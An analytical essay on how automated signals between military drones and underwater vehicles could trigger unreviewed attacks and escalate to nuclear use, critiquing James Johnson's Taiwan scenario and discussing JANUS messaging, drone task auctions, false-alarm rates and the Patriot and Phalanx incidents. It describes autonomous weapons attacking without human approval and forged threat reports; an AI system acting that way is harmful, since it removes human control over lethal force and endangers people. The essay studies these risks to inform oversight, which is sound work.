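# Chains of automated signals between military systems, and the risk of cascading autonomous responses

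## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

Armed forces operate uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the sea and beneath it that can pass data to one another and to people. When one system's output triggers another system's action, the two form a chain. For instance, a reconnaissance vehicle might report a hostile ship, and a drone that receives the report might set off to attack it with no human check in between. A cascade is a chain that branches or feeds back on itself, so that one trigger can produce many responses. These sequences are most worrying between states with nuclear weapons, where an attack without a commander's order could start a war that neither government wanted.

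Nobody has seen a war between nuclear powers fought with AI-enabled weapons, so much of the thinking about this danger has been through fiction. One such story describes the whole sequence, from an automated call for help to a nuclear explosion.

### A distress signal off Taiwan

The story comes from *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), an article in the *Review of International Studies* by James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. The article presents two scenarios about a war over Taiwan. In one, advice from AI systems helps lead both governments into a nuclear exchange. The other centers on a distress signal, a message from an uncrewed system alerting other systems to damage, danger or a detected threat.

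Johnson's scenario is set in 2030, when China invades Taiwan. It assumes that China has the forces to take the island and that both China and the United States have mastered "loyal wingman" drones, which fly alongside crewed aircraft. Chinese stealth fighters and a swarm of these drones, the "Little Dragons", attack Taiwan's air defences and command systems with missiles and cyberattacks. During the assault, the Little Dragons receive a distress signal from a group of autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), uncrewed submersibles that operate without continuous remote control. The AUVs are on reconnaissance off the coast, and the signal warns of an imminent threat from a US carrier group. The drones are low on power and too far away to contact Chinese command, so they decide on their own whether to engage.

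The carrier USS *Ronald Reagan*, on patrol in the South China Sea, then detects a swarm of Chinese "torpedo drones" manoeuvring aggressively. The carrier releases decoys and tries to destroy the swarm with an interceptor. The drones hit the ship in a series of suicide attacks and put it out of action.

In reply, the Pentagon sends a B-21 Raider, a strategic bomber, to make a limited conventional strike on the Yulin naval base on Hainan Island. Yulin is home to China's ballistic-missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles. Beijing sees the raid as an attempt to undermine its nuclear deterrent at sea. It strikes US forces and bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and, at the same time, detonates a nuclear device at high altitude off Hawaii as a warning. The electromagnetic pulse disables unprotected electronics on nearby ships and aircraft but leaves Hawaii undamaged.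 The scenario ends with this first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and neither government can convince the other that it meant to show restraint.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | A person: President Xi |
| AUVs send a distress signal about the carrier group | A machine |
| The Little Dragons settle whether to engage | A machine, out of contact with its controllers |
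| The carrier fires decoys and an interceptor at the torpedo drones | Not stated |
| The torpedo drones cripple the carrier | Apparently a machine; the source of the order is not stated |
| A B-21 sets out to bomb Yulin | People: the Pentagon |
| Choice of weapons, timing and jamming during the raid | A machine, working from a list of pre-approved targets |
| China strikes US forces and bases in Japan and Guam | People: the leadership in Beijing |
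| China detonates a nuclear device off Hawaii | People: the leadership in Beijing |

Machines direct little of the escalation shown in the table. A message from one machine leads another to attack at only one step, early in the sequence. Software helps plan the Yulin raid, but only after people have decided to hit the base. Governments give every order that takes the war from a damaged carrier to a nuclear explosion.

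### Gaps in the story

The story's strangest gap is at the machine-to-machine step. The Little Dragons fly, but the weapons that reach the carrier are "torpedo drones", and Johnson never explains how one leads to the other. Perhaps the AUVs were armed and attacked the ship themselves. Perhaps the Little Dragons passed the task to a separate swarm in the water, which would give the story two unreviewed handovers instead of one. Or the change of name may be a mistake. These readings describe different machines connected in different ways, so an engineer would need to know which was meant before judging whether the episode could happen.

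The scenario also leaves out the pilots. A loyal wingman is a drone that flies with a crewed aircraft, and the Little Dragons arrive with stealth fighters. Johnson says the drones had no oversight from China's "naval ground controllers", but he does not explain why a pilot, presumably the nearest human, could not have made the decision.

It is also unclear whether the AUVs were in any danger. The carrier is on patrol when it meets the torpedo drones, and the story does not show it hunting Chinese submersibles. The carrier makes the first attempt to destroy anything in that encounter when it fires the interceptor at the approaching swarm. A Chinese inquiry and an American one could each honestly conclude that the other side started it.

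In a footnote, Johnson considers an alternative in which a person makes the final decision to attack. He grants that it has ethical and technical merit but sets it aside because he expects the tactical advantages of autonomy to outweigh ethical doubts once engineers overcome the remaining obstacles, such as battery power and swarm communications. But the Little Dragons act alone because their batteries are running down and their command is out of range, which are much the same obstacles that Johnson assumes engineers will have overcome. Their acting alone is therefore the result of a failure, not of a policy of removing people because machines fight better without them, and the navy could have programmed the drones to break off when they lost contact.

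### Earlier versions, and what a scenario can test

Johnson told an earlier version of the story in 2023 for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. It has the same plot but is set in 2027, and it includes a few details missing from the later version. The American drones over Hainan are "waiting for the green light to attack", which suggests that somebody or something still has to approve the strike, though Johnson does not specify who or what. The planners also set a limit on the raid, which is meant to "degrade but not decapitate" Chinese command and control. This limit makes the later misreading easier to follow, because the Chinese have no way to see that the Americans' purpose is restrained.

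The 2023 version of the story illustrated what Johnson called the "AI commander" problem, the risk that a machine given enough of the decision-making becomes a strategic actor in its own right. The 2024 version illustrates the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war while making smaller wars more likely. The plot hardly changed, which is fine for an illustration but suggests that it cannot do much to confirm either argument.

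For the sentence about the distress signal, Johnson cites a scenario that Franz-Stefan Gady published in 2021, which also ran in The Diplomat as *How Chinese Unmanned Platforms Could Degrade Taiwan’s Air Defense*. Gady's scenario contains no distress signal. On the third day of a war in 2030, two Chinese submarines have each launched more than a dozen converted heavyweight torpedoes with AI-enabled sensors, which loiter along the routes that planners expect a US carrier group to take. The torpedoes attack in a swarm after they receive a strike order. Two sink a destroyer and two others wreck the carrier's propellers. In the air, one operator controls each swarm of roughly a dozen drones by satellite. Johnson's "torpedo drones" probably come from this scenario. If so, Johnson removed the strike order. The senior Chinese officer in Gady's version is delighted by the news of the carrier, because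 he had planned for its loss. Gady's scenario also doesn't escalate to nuclear use.

Gady also warns that people have a poor record of predicting future wars and that his scenario may well not come about this decade. Johnson similarly says that his scenarios are meant to "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions behind a theory. They can fairly be said to illustrate those assumptions, but it is harder to accept that they test them. A writer chooses every event in his story, so the ending can never go against his hypothesis, and Johnson himself lists non-falsifiable hypotheses among the weaknesses of the method. His own standards for a good scenario call for hypotheses that go beyond "all other things being equal", yet his hypothesis for this one is that teams of people and AI-enabled machines make unintentional nuclear use more likely, "all else being equal". In the conclusion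 he writes that the article "finds support" for his preferred reading of the paradox, but a story he wrote himself cannot supply that support. It can lay out a sequence in enough detail for other people to see which steps need evidence.

### Autonomy, and people in and on the loop

Johnson calls the Little Dragons "semi-autonomous". Whether that is the right word depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, says that international forums share no definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The most widely quoted definition comes from a Pentagon directive, last updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*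 (2023) reported. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Whether a weapon is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition depends on who picks the target, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. In the scenario as described, no operator picked the carrier group, so the Little Dragons are autonomous weapons when they make their decision, whatever they were when they took off. Orders given before take-off could complicate this. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the Pentagon counts "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as a specific target group. If a Chinese commander had named this carrier group in advance, the drones might still qualify as semi-autonomous. A standing instruction to attack any ship that threatens a Chinese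 vehicle would probably be too broad to qualify them.

Academic writers more often describe where a person stands in relation to a loop of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The same machine can move between the two. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can run an entire mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. A customer could change that by adopting a new procedure, without changing the hardware.

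If the radio link is lost, a weapon that needs approval for every attack must hold its fire, provided that its makers built it to wait. But a weapon that may attack unless a supervisor vetoes it can keep attacking, because a supervisor who has lost contact cannot object, and the Little Dragons behave like this second kind.

None of these phrases guarantees much by itself. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis from before the policy's 2023 update, observed that US policy neither required a human in the loop nor contained the phrase. The US Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. That wording may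 change, since a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive, according to Just Security. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported.

Human review is a stricter standard than having a human in the loop. It means that a person judges a particular engagement with enough time and information to refuse it. An officer who has two seconds to approve a target on a screen is in the loop but has not reviewed the engagement.

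### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

Writers on nuclear crises distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible authority intended, such as a missile launch caused by a fault. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act by someone who does not expect the rival to see it as escalatory.

The attack on the *Ronald Reagan* looks accidental, though Johnson never says what Beijing wanted. China was at war over Taiwan, and its leaders might have been glad to see the carrier disabled. If they had authorised their drones beforehand to select a response to American ships without human approval, "accidental" would be too generous a description. The bombing of Yulin is easier to classify. The escalation was inadvertent, because Washington chose the strike and meant it to be limited, while Beijing saw an attack on the submarines that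 secured its ability to retaliate.

The explosion off Hawaii is harder to reconcile with Johnson's hypothesis, which concerns unintentional nuclear use, because in his story China detonates the weapon deliberately to send a signal. The detonation is unintentional only in the looser sense that neither government wanted the crisis to reach the point where one of them would think such a signal necessary. Since people were already in charge of the weapon, a requirement for human control would not have prevented its use.

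### The argument in five premises

Without its characters and aircraft, the argument that automated signals could lead to nuclear war comes down to five claims.

1. Militaries will wire signals to responses, so that one machine's distress signal becomes another machine's reason to attack.
2. No person will review the response before it happens.
3. Responses will multiply. Each one will trigger, on average, more than one further response; in the language of epidemics, the reproduction number (R) will be above one.
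4. The rival will answer in kind, treating what the machines did as an act of the state that owns them.
5. The fighting will draw in nuclear forces, because one side comes to fear for its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

Each of the five claims needs its own kind of evidence, and a strong case for one does little to support the next. To illustrate, if each claim had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold one time in 32. But a war at sea could offer many occasions for the sequence to start, so even a small chance on each occasion could add up to a serious risk.

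Johnson's story does not use all five, because automated responses never multiply in it. One distress signal leads to one attack, and from then on governments respond to each other at their usual speed. The claim about multiplying responses applies to a faster kind of disaster, often called a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides set each other off before people can intervene. The slower version needs only one unreviewed attack and two governments that misread each other afterwards. In that version, officials have some time between the loss of the carrier and the raid on Yulin to ask what the drones were doing there, which they might not have in a flash war.

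## How one machine's distress signal becomes another machine's task

The first of the five claims is that militaries will connect one machine's distress signal to another machine's attack. Johnson's story covers this step in one sentence. Building the connection would require a message that contains a target, a way to get that message out of the sea to an aircraft, and software that turns it into a task for a particular drone.

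### Four messages that pass for distress

"Distress signal" is a loose term for at least four kinds of message. A fault report describes the sender's own condition, such as a leak or a failing battery. A loss-of-contact notice reports that a vehicle has gone silent, so it has to come from another source. A threat report describes something outside the vehicle, such as a warship on a certain course. A request for help calls for action by other systems.

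| Message | Sender | What it describes | Does it supply a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault report | The damaged vehicle | Its own condition | No |
| Loss-of-contact notice | A neighbour or a controller | Another vehicle's silence | No |
| Threat report | The vehicle that detects the threat | An outside object and its position | Yes |
| Request for help | The vehicle in trouble | The action it needs | Only if it asks for an attack or comes with a threat report |

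A fault report or a loss-of-contact notice can't prompt an attack by itself, because an attack needs a target. A drone that receives an AUV's leak report has the AUV's position but no information about an enemy. Silence is even less informative. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes a team of research AUVs in which a lead vehicle polls the others for their status one at a time, over links that often fail. A missing answer could mean a sunk vehicle, a flat battery or a noisy patch of water.

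A threat report can also arise indirectly. Suppose a fleet loses contact with three AUVs in an hour, all within a few kilometres of the same destroyer. A program could infer that the destroyer sank them and issue its own threat report. Other machines would then have a target based only on three lost contacts and an unconfirmed inference. Safeguards that cover only threat reports from vehicles would miss this one.

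Johnson's signal is a threat report, since it warns of a carrier group. He doesn't say whether the AUVs also asked for help.

### Getting the message out of the water

Seawater absorbs radio waves. At the frequencies that ordinary communications use, radio penetrates only a few centimetres below the surface, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026), a survey of ways to link networks at sea, on land, in the air and in space. Much lower frequencies go deeper, but Furgolle's *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, notes that they require antennas between several kilometres and several thousand kilometres long. Navies use these frequencies to send data to submarines at low rates, but a small AUV could not reply in the same way.

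Light does better over very short distances. The same survey cites experiments in which lasers carried 10 gigabits per second through 28 to 38 metres of coastal water. Two vehicles side by side could exchange video at that rate, but a vehicle a kilometre away would receive nothing.

That leaves sound, with one acoustic modem turning data into tones and another turning the tones back into data. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a message takes about 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. Radio covers the same distance through air in a ten-thousandth of a second.

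Sound also carries little data, and less of it as the distance grows. *Challenges, Threats, Security Issues and New Trends of Underwater Wireless Sensor Networks*, a review of the technology, puts the maximum at more than 100 kilobits per second for short links and about 10 for long ones. Cheap equipment is much slower. The research fleet with the lead vehicle sends 30 bytes, or about 30 letters of text, every four seconds, which is 60 bits per second. A better modem, described in *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System*, reached 6 kilobits per second within 10 kilometres in sea trials, a hundred times that rate. Temperature, pressure and salinity also bend the path of sound, so a modem can lose contact with a nearby vehicle and still hear a more distant one.

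An aircraft can't pick up these sounds, so something at or near the surface has to receive them and retransmit the message by radio. NATO describes gateway buoys that do this, with radio links to nearby platforms or to satellites. An AUV could also make its own connection by releasing a buoy, raising a mast or towing an antenna at shallow depth, but Furgolle thinks none of these particularly suits a small vehicle. The AUV could instead surface, if its controllers accept the risk that somebody sees it.

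Johnson's scenario has another gap. The Little Dragons are too far away to contact Chinese command, yet they receive a message from vehicles under the sea, so there must be a relay that Johnson doesn't mention. If it was a buoy with a satellite link, it could have sent the same message to a headquarters at the same time, and an officer would have known about the carrier group as soon as the drones did. The scenario works only if the relay had just a short-range radio, or if an American jammer blocked the satellite link but not the local one. Either is plausible in a war over Taiwan. But then whether a person is involved depends partly on which radio the buoy carries, and a navy worried about unreviewed attacks could fit a different one.

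### What JANUS can carry

The best-documented format for such messages is JANUS, a digital standard for underwater sound that NATO adopted in 2017. Before JANUS, vehicles could exchange digital messages under water only if they carried matching equipment from one manufacturer, according to the NATO Standardization Office's *Digital Underwater Signalling Standard for Network Node Discovery and Interoperability* (2017). An AUV in trouble could therefore have alerted only vehicles with matching equipment.

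Submarine crews in trouble used an underwater telephone. *A Paradigm Shift for Interoperable Submarine Rescue Operations* (Alves, Petroccia and colleagues, 2018) explains that crews and rescuers spelled out messages in the phonetic alphabet, and that the submarine had to spare an operator for the job. In 2017, NATO's maritime research centre took JANUS, a digital alternative, to a rescue exercise. Digital messages free the operator and avoid misheard words, and unlike the telephone, they let machines communicate directly. These are good reasons to replace a voice link in a rescue, but the change removes a person who used to hear every call.

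The JANUS standard divides the band from 9.44 to 13.6 kilohertz, which is within human hearing, into 13 pairs of tones. The transmitter hops from pair to pair, playing one tone of each pair for a zero and the other for a one. An error-correcting code expands the 64-bit basic message into 144 short pulses, and a fixed pattern of 32 more goes in front so that the receiver can synchronise. Li and Zheng's *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands* lists the standard's pulse length as 6.26 milliseconds, so the 176 pulses take about 1.1 seconds.

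Most of the 64 bits are used for housekeeping, including codes for the type of user and type of message, and a checksum that catches transmission errors. The sender has 26 bits for the content itself, which allow about 67 million different values, enough for a rough position or a code for a type of ship. For longer messages, the sender can attach a payload of up to 480 bytes, according to *Implementation and Testing of the JANUS Standard* (Sura, Pfetsch and colleagues, 2017), which reports on tests at a US Navy laboratory. At the standard's usual 80 bits per second, a full payload takes 48 seconds to send.

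Range is a tighter limit. Developers expect the standard band to work up to 6 kilometres, according to the trade publisher UST Media. A message travelling 30 kilometres would therefore need four relays, making five hops. The sound would still spend 20 seconds in the water, and each hop would add 1.1 seconds of transmission, for a total of about 25 seconds even if the relays process the message instantly. The alternative to relays is a much lower band, where sound travels farther. Li and Zheng cite a field experiment at 300 to 400 hertz that achieved 200 bits per second over 33 kilometres.

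A delay of 25 seconds is long for machines, but it would do little to disrupt an attack. An aircraft carrier at 30 knots moves about 400 metres in that time, not much more than its own length. The delay also doesn't give anyone time to think, because nobody at the receiving end knows the message is coming.

The low data rate matters more. Suppose an officer wants to see a photograph of the ship before approving an attack. At 80 bits per second, even a 100-kilobyte file would take two hours and 47 minutes to send. In practice the officer would get the AUV's conclusion, a ship type and a position, without the evidence behind it. The 6-kilobit modem would send the same photograph in a little over two minutes if the receiver was within 10 kilometres. A fleet could therefore give its officers evidence to judge if its owners paid for better modems and put relays closer together.

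Sura and colleagues suggest that buoys, submarines and uncrewed vehicles could use JANUS for distress signals. The format's existing emergency messages help a rescue ship find sailors in a crippled submarine, a very different purpose from the one in Johnson's story. The examples in *JANUS Messages*, a manual from the manufacturer Popoto Modem, have fields for the sender's position, depth and course, the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the air, and the number of survivors, but none for an enemy. A separate class of message, modelled on the system that merchant ships use to broadcast their positions, covers other objects. The example of this class has a field for an object's type but none for its allegiance.

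NATO replaced the 2017 edition of the standard in 2024, so the list of messages may have grown. A navy could also put a threat report in a free-form payload or define its own message class, since JANUS reserves 256 user classes for countries and organisations. China would presumably use its own format. In each case, someone would have to decide to create a threat report and then connect it to a weapon. Adopting the standard emergency messages does neither, which weakens the first claim. It would be wrong to treat progress in underwater distress signalling as progress towards automated attack.

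An AUV may also have reason not to send the message at all. In *Aquatic Tiger*, a 2025 wargame on a Taiwan conflict by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, the long-range AUVs relied on instructions given before the mission because transmissions could reveal them, and they handed over most of their data afterwards (Garlauskas 2026). An AUV that sends an alarm near a carrier group may well reveal itself to every sonar in the escort. Its owners would want it to stay quiet unless the information was worth losing the vehicle for, as a warning of an approaching carrier might be.

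### From message to task

Once the aircraft have the message, their software usually starts interpreting it by forming a track, a running estimate of where an object is, where it is going and what it is. If two AUVs report ships 3 kilometres apart, the software has to determine whether there are two ships, or one ship and a navigation error. A mistake can produce a track for a ship that doesn't exist. Identifying an object is harder than locating it. Furgolle notes that software for recognising objects under water still lags behind its equivalents for land and air, and that classifying objects without outside help remains a challenge.

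A rule then matches the track to a task. For example, it might create a task to attack any hostile warship that comes within 20 kilometres of a friendly vehicle. If the word "attack" in the rule were changed to "shadow", the drones would instead follow the carrier at a distance and send pictures. The threat report becomes an attack at this step because of a rule that a person wrote, possibly months earlier and with some other situation in mind.

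The team still has to choose a drone for the task, often by auction. In the version known as contract net, one machine acts as manager. It announces the task, collects bids from the others and awards the task to the best bidder. Suppose three drones fly at 200 kilometres per hour. One is 40 kilometres from the target and bids 12 minutes. Another is 60 kilometres away and bids 18. The third is closest but has no weapon, so it doesn't bid, and the drone that bid 12 minutes wins. If the manager crashes or loses its radio, the auction stops.

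The consensus-based bundle algorithm assigns tasks without a manager. Each drone builds its own ordered list of tasks, its bundle, by repeatedly adding whichever task improves its score most. It then sends its neighbours the highest bid it has recorded for each task and the name of the bidder. A drone that finds a higher bid than its own gives up that task and every task it added later, because it valued the later tasks on the assumption that it would do the lost one first. The drones repeat this until they agree on which drone does each task. A team with no contact with its controllers, like the Little Dragons, could divide up its work this way.

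If the network splits, two groups of drones that can't communicate with each other may each assign a drone to the same task. This wastes some fuel in a search, but in an attack it may mean that a ship faces two strikes when the planners expected one. The other side has no way of knowing that the second strike was a mistake.

Auctions would be slow under water. If the bidders were 30 kilometres apart, the announcement, the bids and the award would each take 20 seconds to arrive, so one simple round would last at least a minute. Drones in the air could finish the same round by radio in a fraction of a second. In a chain like Johnson's, the message reaches the surface slowly, and the aircraft then divide up the work almost at once.

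An auction compares the bidders but doesn't assess whether anybody should carry out the task. The score may include fuel, flying time and the chance of a hit, but it won't include the chance of a wider war unless somebody adds it, and it's hard to see what number they would use.

In the last step before action, the software checks the assignment against limits that people set in advance, such as permitted areas, permitted types of target and a list of things the drones must not attack. This check will stop a drone from attacking a ship outside the permitted area, but it won't catch a false report of a carrier inside that area, because the report satisfies every rule.

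### Where a person could be inserted

A navy could put a person at any of these steps. An operator at the relay could read each message before passing it on, an analyst could confirm the identity of a track, and a commander could approve the creation of an attack task or the final assignment.

The relay is probably the worst place for a human check. The operator would see every message from the fleet, most of them routine, without context from other sensors. A commander reviewing the final assignment would see a single proposed attack, with a target and a chosen drone. This review need not add much delay, because the drone in the example above flies for 12 minutes before it reaches the ship, and the commander could ask for a second look during the flight. This works only if the drone needs permission to fire on arrival, separate from its assignment to the target.

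Existing teams of undersea robots give people a smaller role. NATO explains that one robot could find something and call the others "without requiring direct human intervention", while engineers ashore monitor the messages and step in if needed. In the research fleet with the lead vehicle, an operator watches on a screen and can abort the mission through an acoustic beacon. Both arrangements put a person on the loop but depend on the same link the machines use. An order to abort takes as long to cross 30 kilometres of water as the message that made it necessary, and it may not arrive.

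### False alarms and forgeries

Even a reliable fleet will produce false reports if it is large enough. Suppose a navy operates 200 vehicles, and each one sends a single false threat report per 1,000 hours. The rate is invented for the sake of the example, but it would be respectable for a machine that has to recognise ships by sound. A thousand hours is about six weeks of continuous work. For the whole fleet the sum is:

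200 vehicles × 1 false report per 1,000 hours = 0.2 false reports per hour

The fleet would average one false report every five hours, or nearly five a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without one is less than 1%. With sensors ten times as good, the fleet would still send a false report about every two days.

How much this matters depends on how many real threats the fleet meets. If it also meets one a day, about five in six of its threat reports will be false. Most false reports would not lead to an attack, because no armed drone would be in range or the rule check would reject the task. But if one in a hundred did, the fleet would launch a mistaken attack about every three weeks.

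One remedy is to require a matching report from a second vehicle. Suppose each vehicle has four neighbours, and the software acts only if one of them sends a matching report within ten minutes. False reports would then trigger a response about once every ten months instead of once every five hours. This estimate assumes that the neighbours' errors are independent. Vehicles running the same software in the same water may well misread the same fishing boat in the same way, in which case the second report would add no evidence.

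This arithmetic doesn't apply to deliberate deception. JANUS is an open standard, and Potter, Alves and colleagues (2014), in *The JANUS Underwater Communications Standard*, present it as a format for which anyone can build a transmitter. This openness is a large part of its value to rescuers. A message's checksum shows that it arrived intact, but not who sent it. Without authentication, a proof of the sender's identity, a receiver has no good way to tell a forged threat report from a real one. A forger can also choose the worst moment to send a report, whereas random errors are spread over quiet weeks as well as tense ones. The forger might not belong to either side in the crisis.

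### Tests and announcements

Engineers showed some years ago that undersea machines from different manufacturers can exchange messages. At an exercise off Portugal in September 2019, JANUS linked a survey ship, a submarine and several uncrewed vehicles on and below the surface, according to Janes' *NATO exercise explores unmanned and underwater connectivity*. Two months later, equipment from seven companies exchanged data at a trial in Italy (Petroccia, Ferreira and Yunes, 2020).

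Recent tests come closer to turning a message into a task. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes AUVs whose mission software turned objectives into acoustic network commands and received real-time network feedback. The first claim depends on this connection between a vehicle's planning and its messages, which the team tested in coastal water as well as in a simulator. However, the vehicles used fixed message routes, which suited a small and fairly stable network, unlike a fleet that is losing vehicles and relays in a battle.

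NATO has also tested a common format for assigning tasks to uncrewed maritime vehicles and receiving their reports. Furgolle says that participants used the format in Baltic Sea trials and the alliance's annual exercises, and changed it substantially as they went. The format could carry a task from a machine as easily as one from an officer, though that doesn't mean NATO intends to let machines issue attack orders. Furgolle considers fully autonomous underwater operations "embryonic" and finds that most "autonomous" underwater drones are in practice remotely operated or supervised.

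Stated plans go well beyond this. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" using classified capabilities, which outsiders cannot check. The long-range AUVs in the *Aquatic Tiger* wargame were still in development, and no military had fielded them in large numbers or used them in combat, so the organisers had to assume what they would be able to do in a few years' time. In the game, AUVs swarmed and sank Chinese ships in the Luzon Strait, but the people running it decided that outcome, so it is not evidence that the weapons work. Garlauskas concludes that even under these generous assumptions, poor communications would prevent AUVs from changing tasks as quickly as aircraft can.

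Seabed sensors are harder to assess because navies say little about their operational networks, which they value chiefly for tracking submarines. NATO runs a permanent network of acoustic equipment on the floor of La Spezia harbour, cabled to the shore, but it is a test facility. A cabled sensor would avoid the slow acoustic link, and its reports would normally reach a staffed building before a drone.

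None of these tests, as described, connected a submerged vehicle's threat report to an armed aircraft. Combining short-range and long-range underwater links in a single system, and connecting that system to the surface and beyond, is still an open engineering problem, according to the survey of linked networks. The survey also finds almost no systematic study of how surface gateways perform in real sea conditions. Simple gateways exist, so the main obstacle is making them reliable in rough water and under attack. A chain could start more easily on the surface, where an uncrewed boat can reach an aircraft directly by radio. Ukraine has used such boats against Russia, with people operating them remotely.

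## How human review drops out of the decision to fire

The second claim is that nobody will review the response before it happens. Human review can disappear in four ways, and a navy could test for each.

| How the review disappears | A test for it |
|---|---|
| A commander delegates the decision before the mission | Could the commander have named this target when giving the order? |
| Communications fail | If somebody cuts the link, does the weapon hold its fire? |
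| There is too little time | Can the operator check the machine's report against a second source before the deadline? |
| A person approves without judging | If somebody plants false targets among the real ones, does the operator refuse them? |

An order to attack one particular carrier passes the first test if the situation hasn't changed much since the commander gave it. A standing order to attack any ship that threatens a friendly vehicle fails, because the commander will learn only afterwards which ship the drones attacked. Engineers can run the second test in a hangar and the third with little more than a stopwatch. The fourth needs planted errors because a count of refusals alone doesn't show whether an operator who never refuses a target is careless or has a very good machine.

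On Johnson's account, the Little Dragons fail the first two tests. That alone doesn't mean their designers made a mistake, since some weapons would be useless if they waited for a person to approve firing.

### Mines and ship guns

Weapons have fired on a sensor's signal for decades. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine was a capsule moored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. When its sensors detected a submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which searched for the target by itself. The process had the same steps as Johnson's chain (a detection, a message and an attack), but the message stayed inside the capsule.

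The officer who laid a CAPTOR mine chose a place and a class of target. He would have failed the first test because he couldn't have said which submarine the torpedo would hit. But the mine stayed where the navy put it, held one torpedo and received no reports from other machines, so one detection could cause only one attack. A dozen armed aircraft following a similar rule, using reports from 200 vehicles, would cover far more sea and could send several weapons after one false report.

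Ship guns work automatically for a different reason, which is lack of time. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies use as a last defence against missiles, can detect, track and fire at a target without a further order once the crew has put it in automatic mode. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second would reach the ship about 83 seconds after coming over the horizon 25 kilometres away. If the gun can hit it only in the last 1.5 kilometres, it has five seconds to do so. Nobody can review an engagement in that time, so the crew has to use its judgement earlier, when it decides whether to switch on automatic mode.

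In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* responded to an Iraqi missile attack by releasing chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. One ship's defensive measure had triggered another ship's gun without a person deciding whether to fire. This is a real example of the link Johnson imagined, though it involved two ships on the same side and went no further.

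### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Their crews had more time than a Phalanx crew has, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the 2004 report of the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, an American crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an unknown object descending towards the battery. The software had classified the object as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria it used were based on many such missiles around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq.

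The battery crew could check the report only by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed without the airmen knowing. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery crew could reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, but it had no wider picture of the air traffic. It had about a minute to decide, and it fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

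A person was in the loop throughout, and a minute was enough for one check. But neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder replies to a query, so the query could not help the crew tell them apart. The engagement fails the third test because the crew had no effective second source.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot operators mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, a headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. If so, the person who gave the order thought the decision to fire was still to come.

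A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This would suit a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misread one flight in 10,000, a rate invented for illustration, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Operators who trusted every alarm would have attacked a friendly aircraft about once a week. The board recommended giving operators more control.

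### Approving without judging

A paper on The Forge, an Australian military website, explains why operators come to trust machines too much. Automation turns a person from a controller into a monitor, and people are bad at noticing rare faults when they have nothing to do but watch. The paper's civilian example is Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed in Florida in 1972, killing 101 people. The crew was busy with a faulty indicator light and didn't notice that the autopilot had begun a slow descent.

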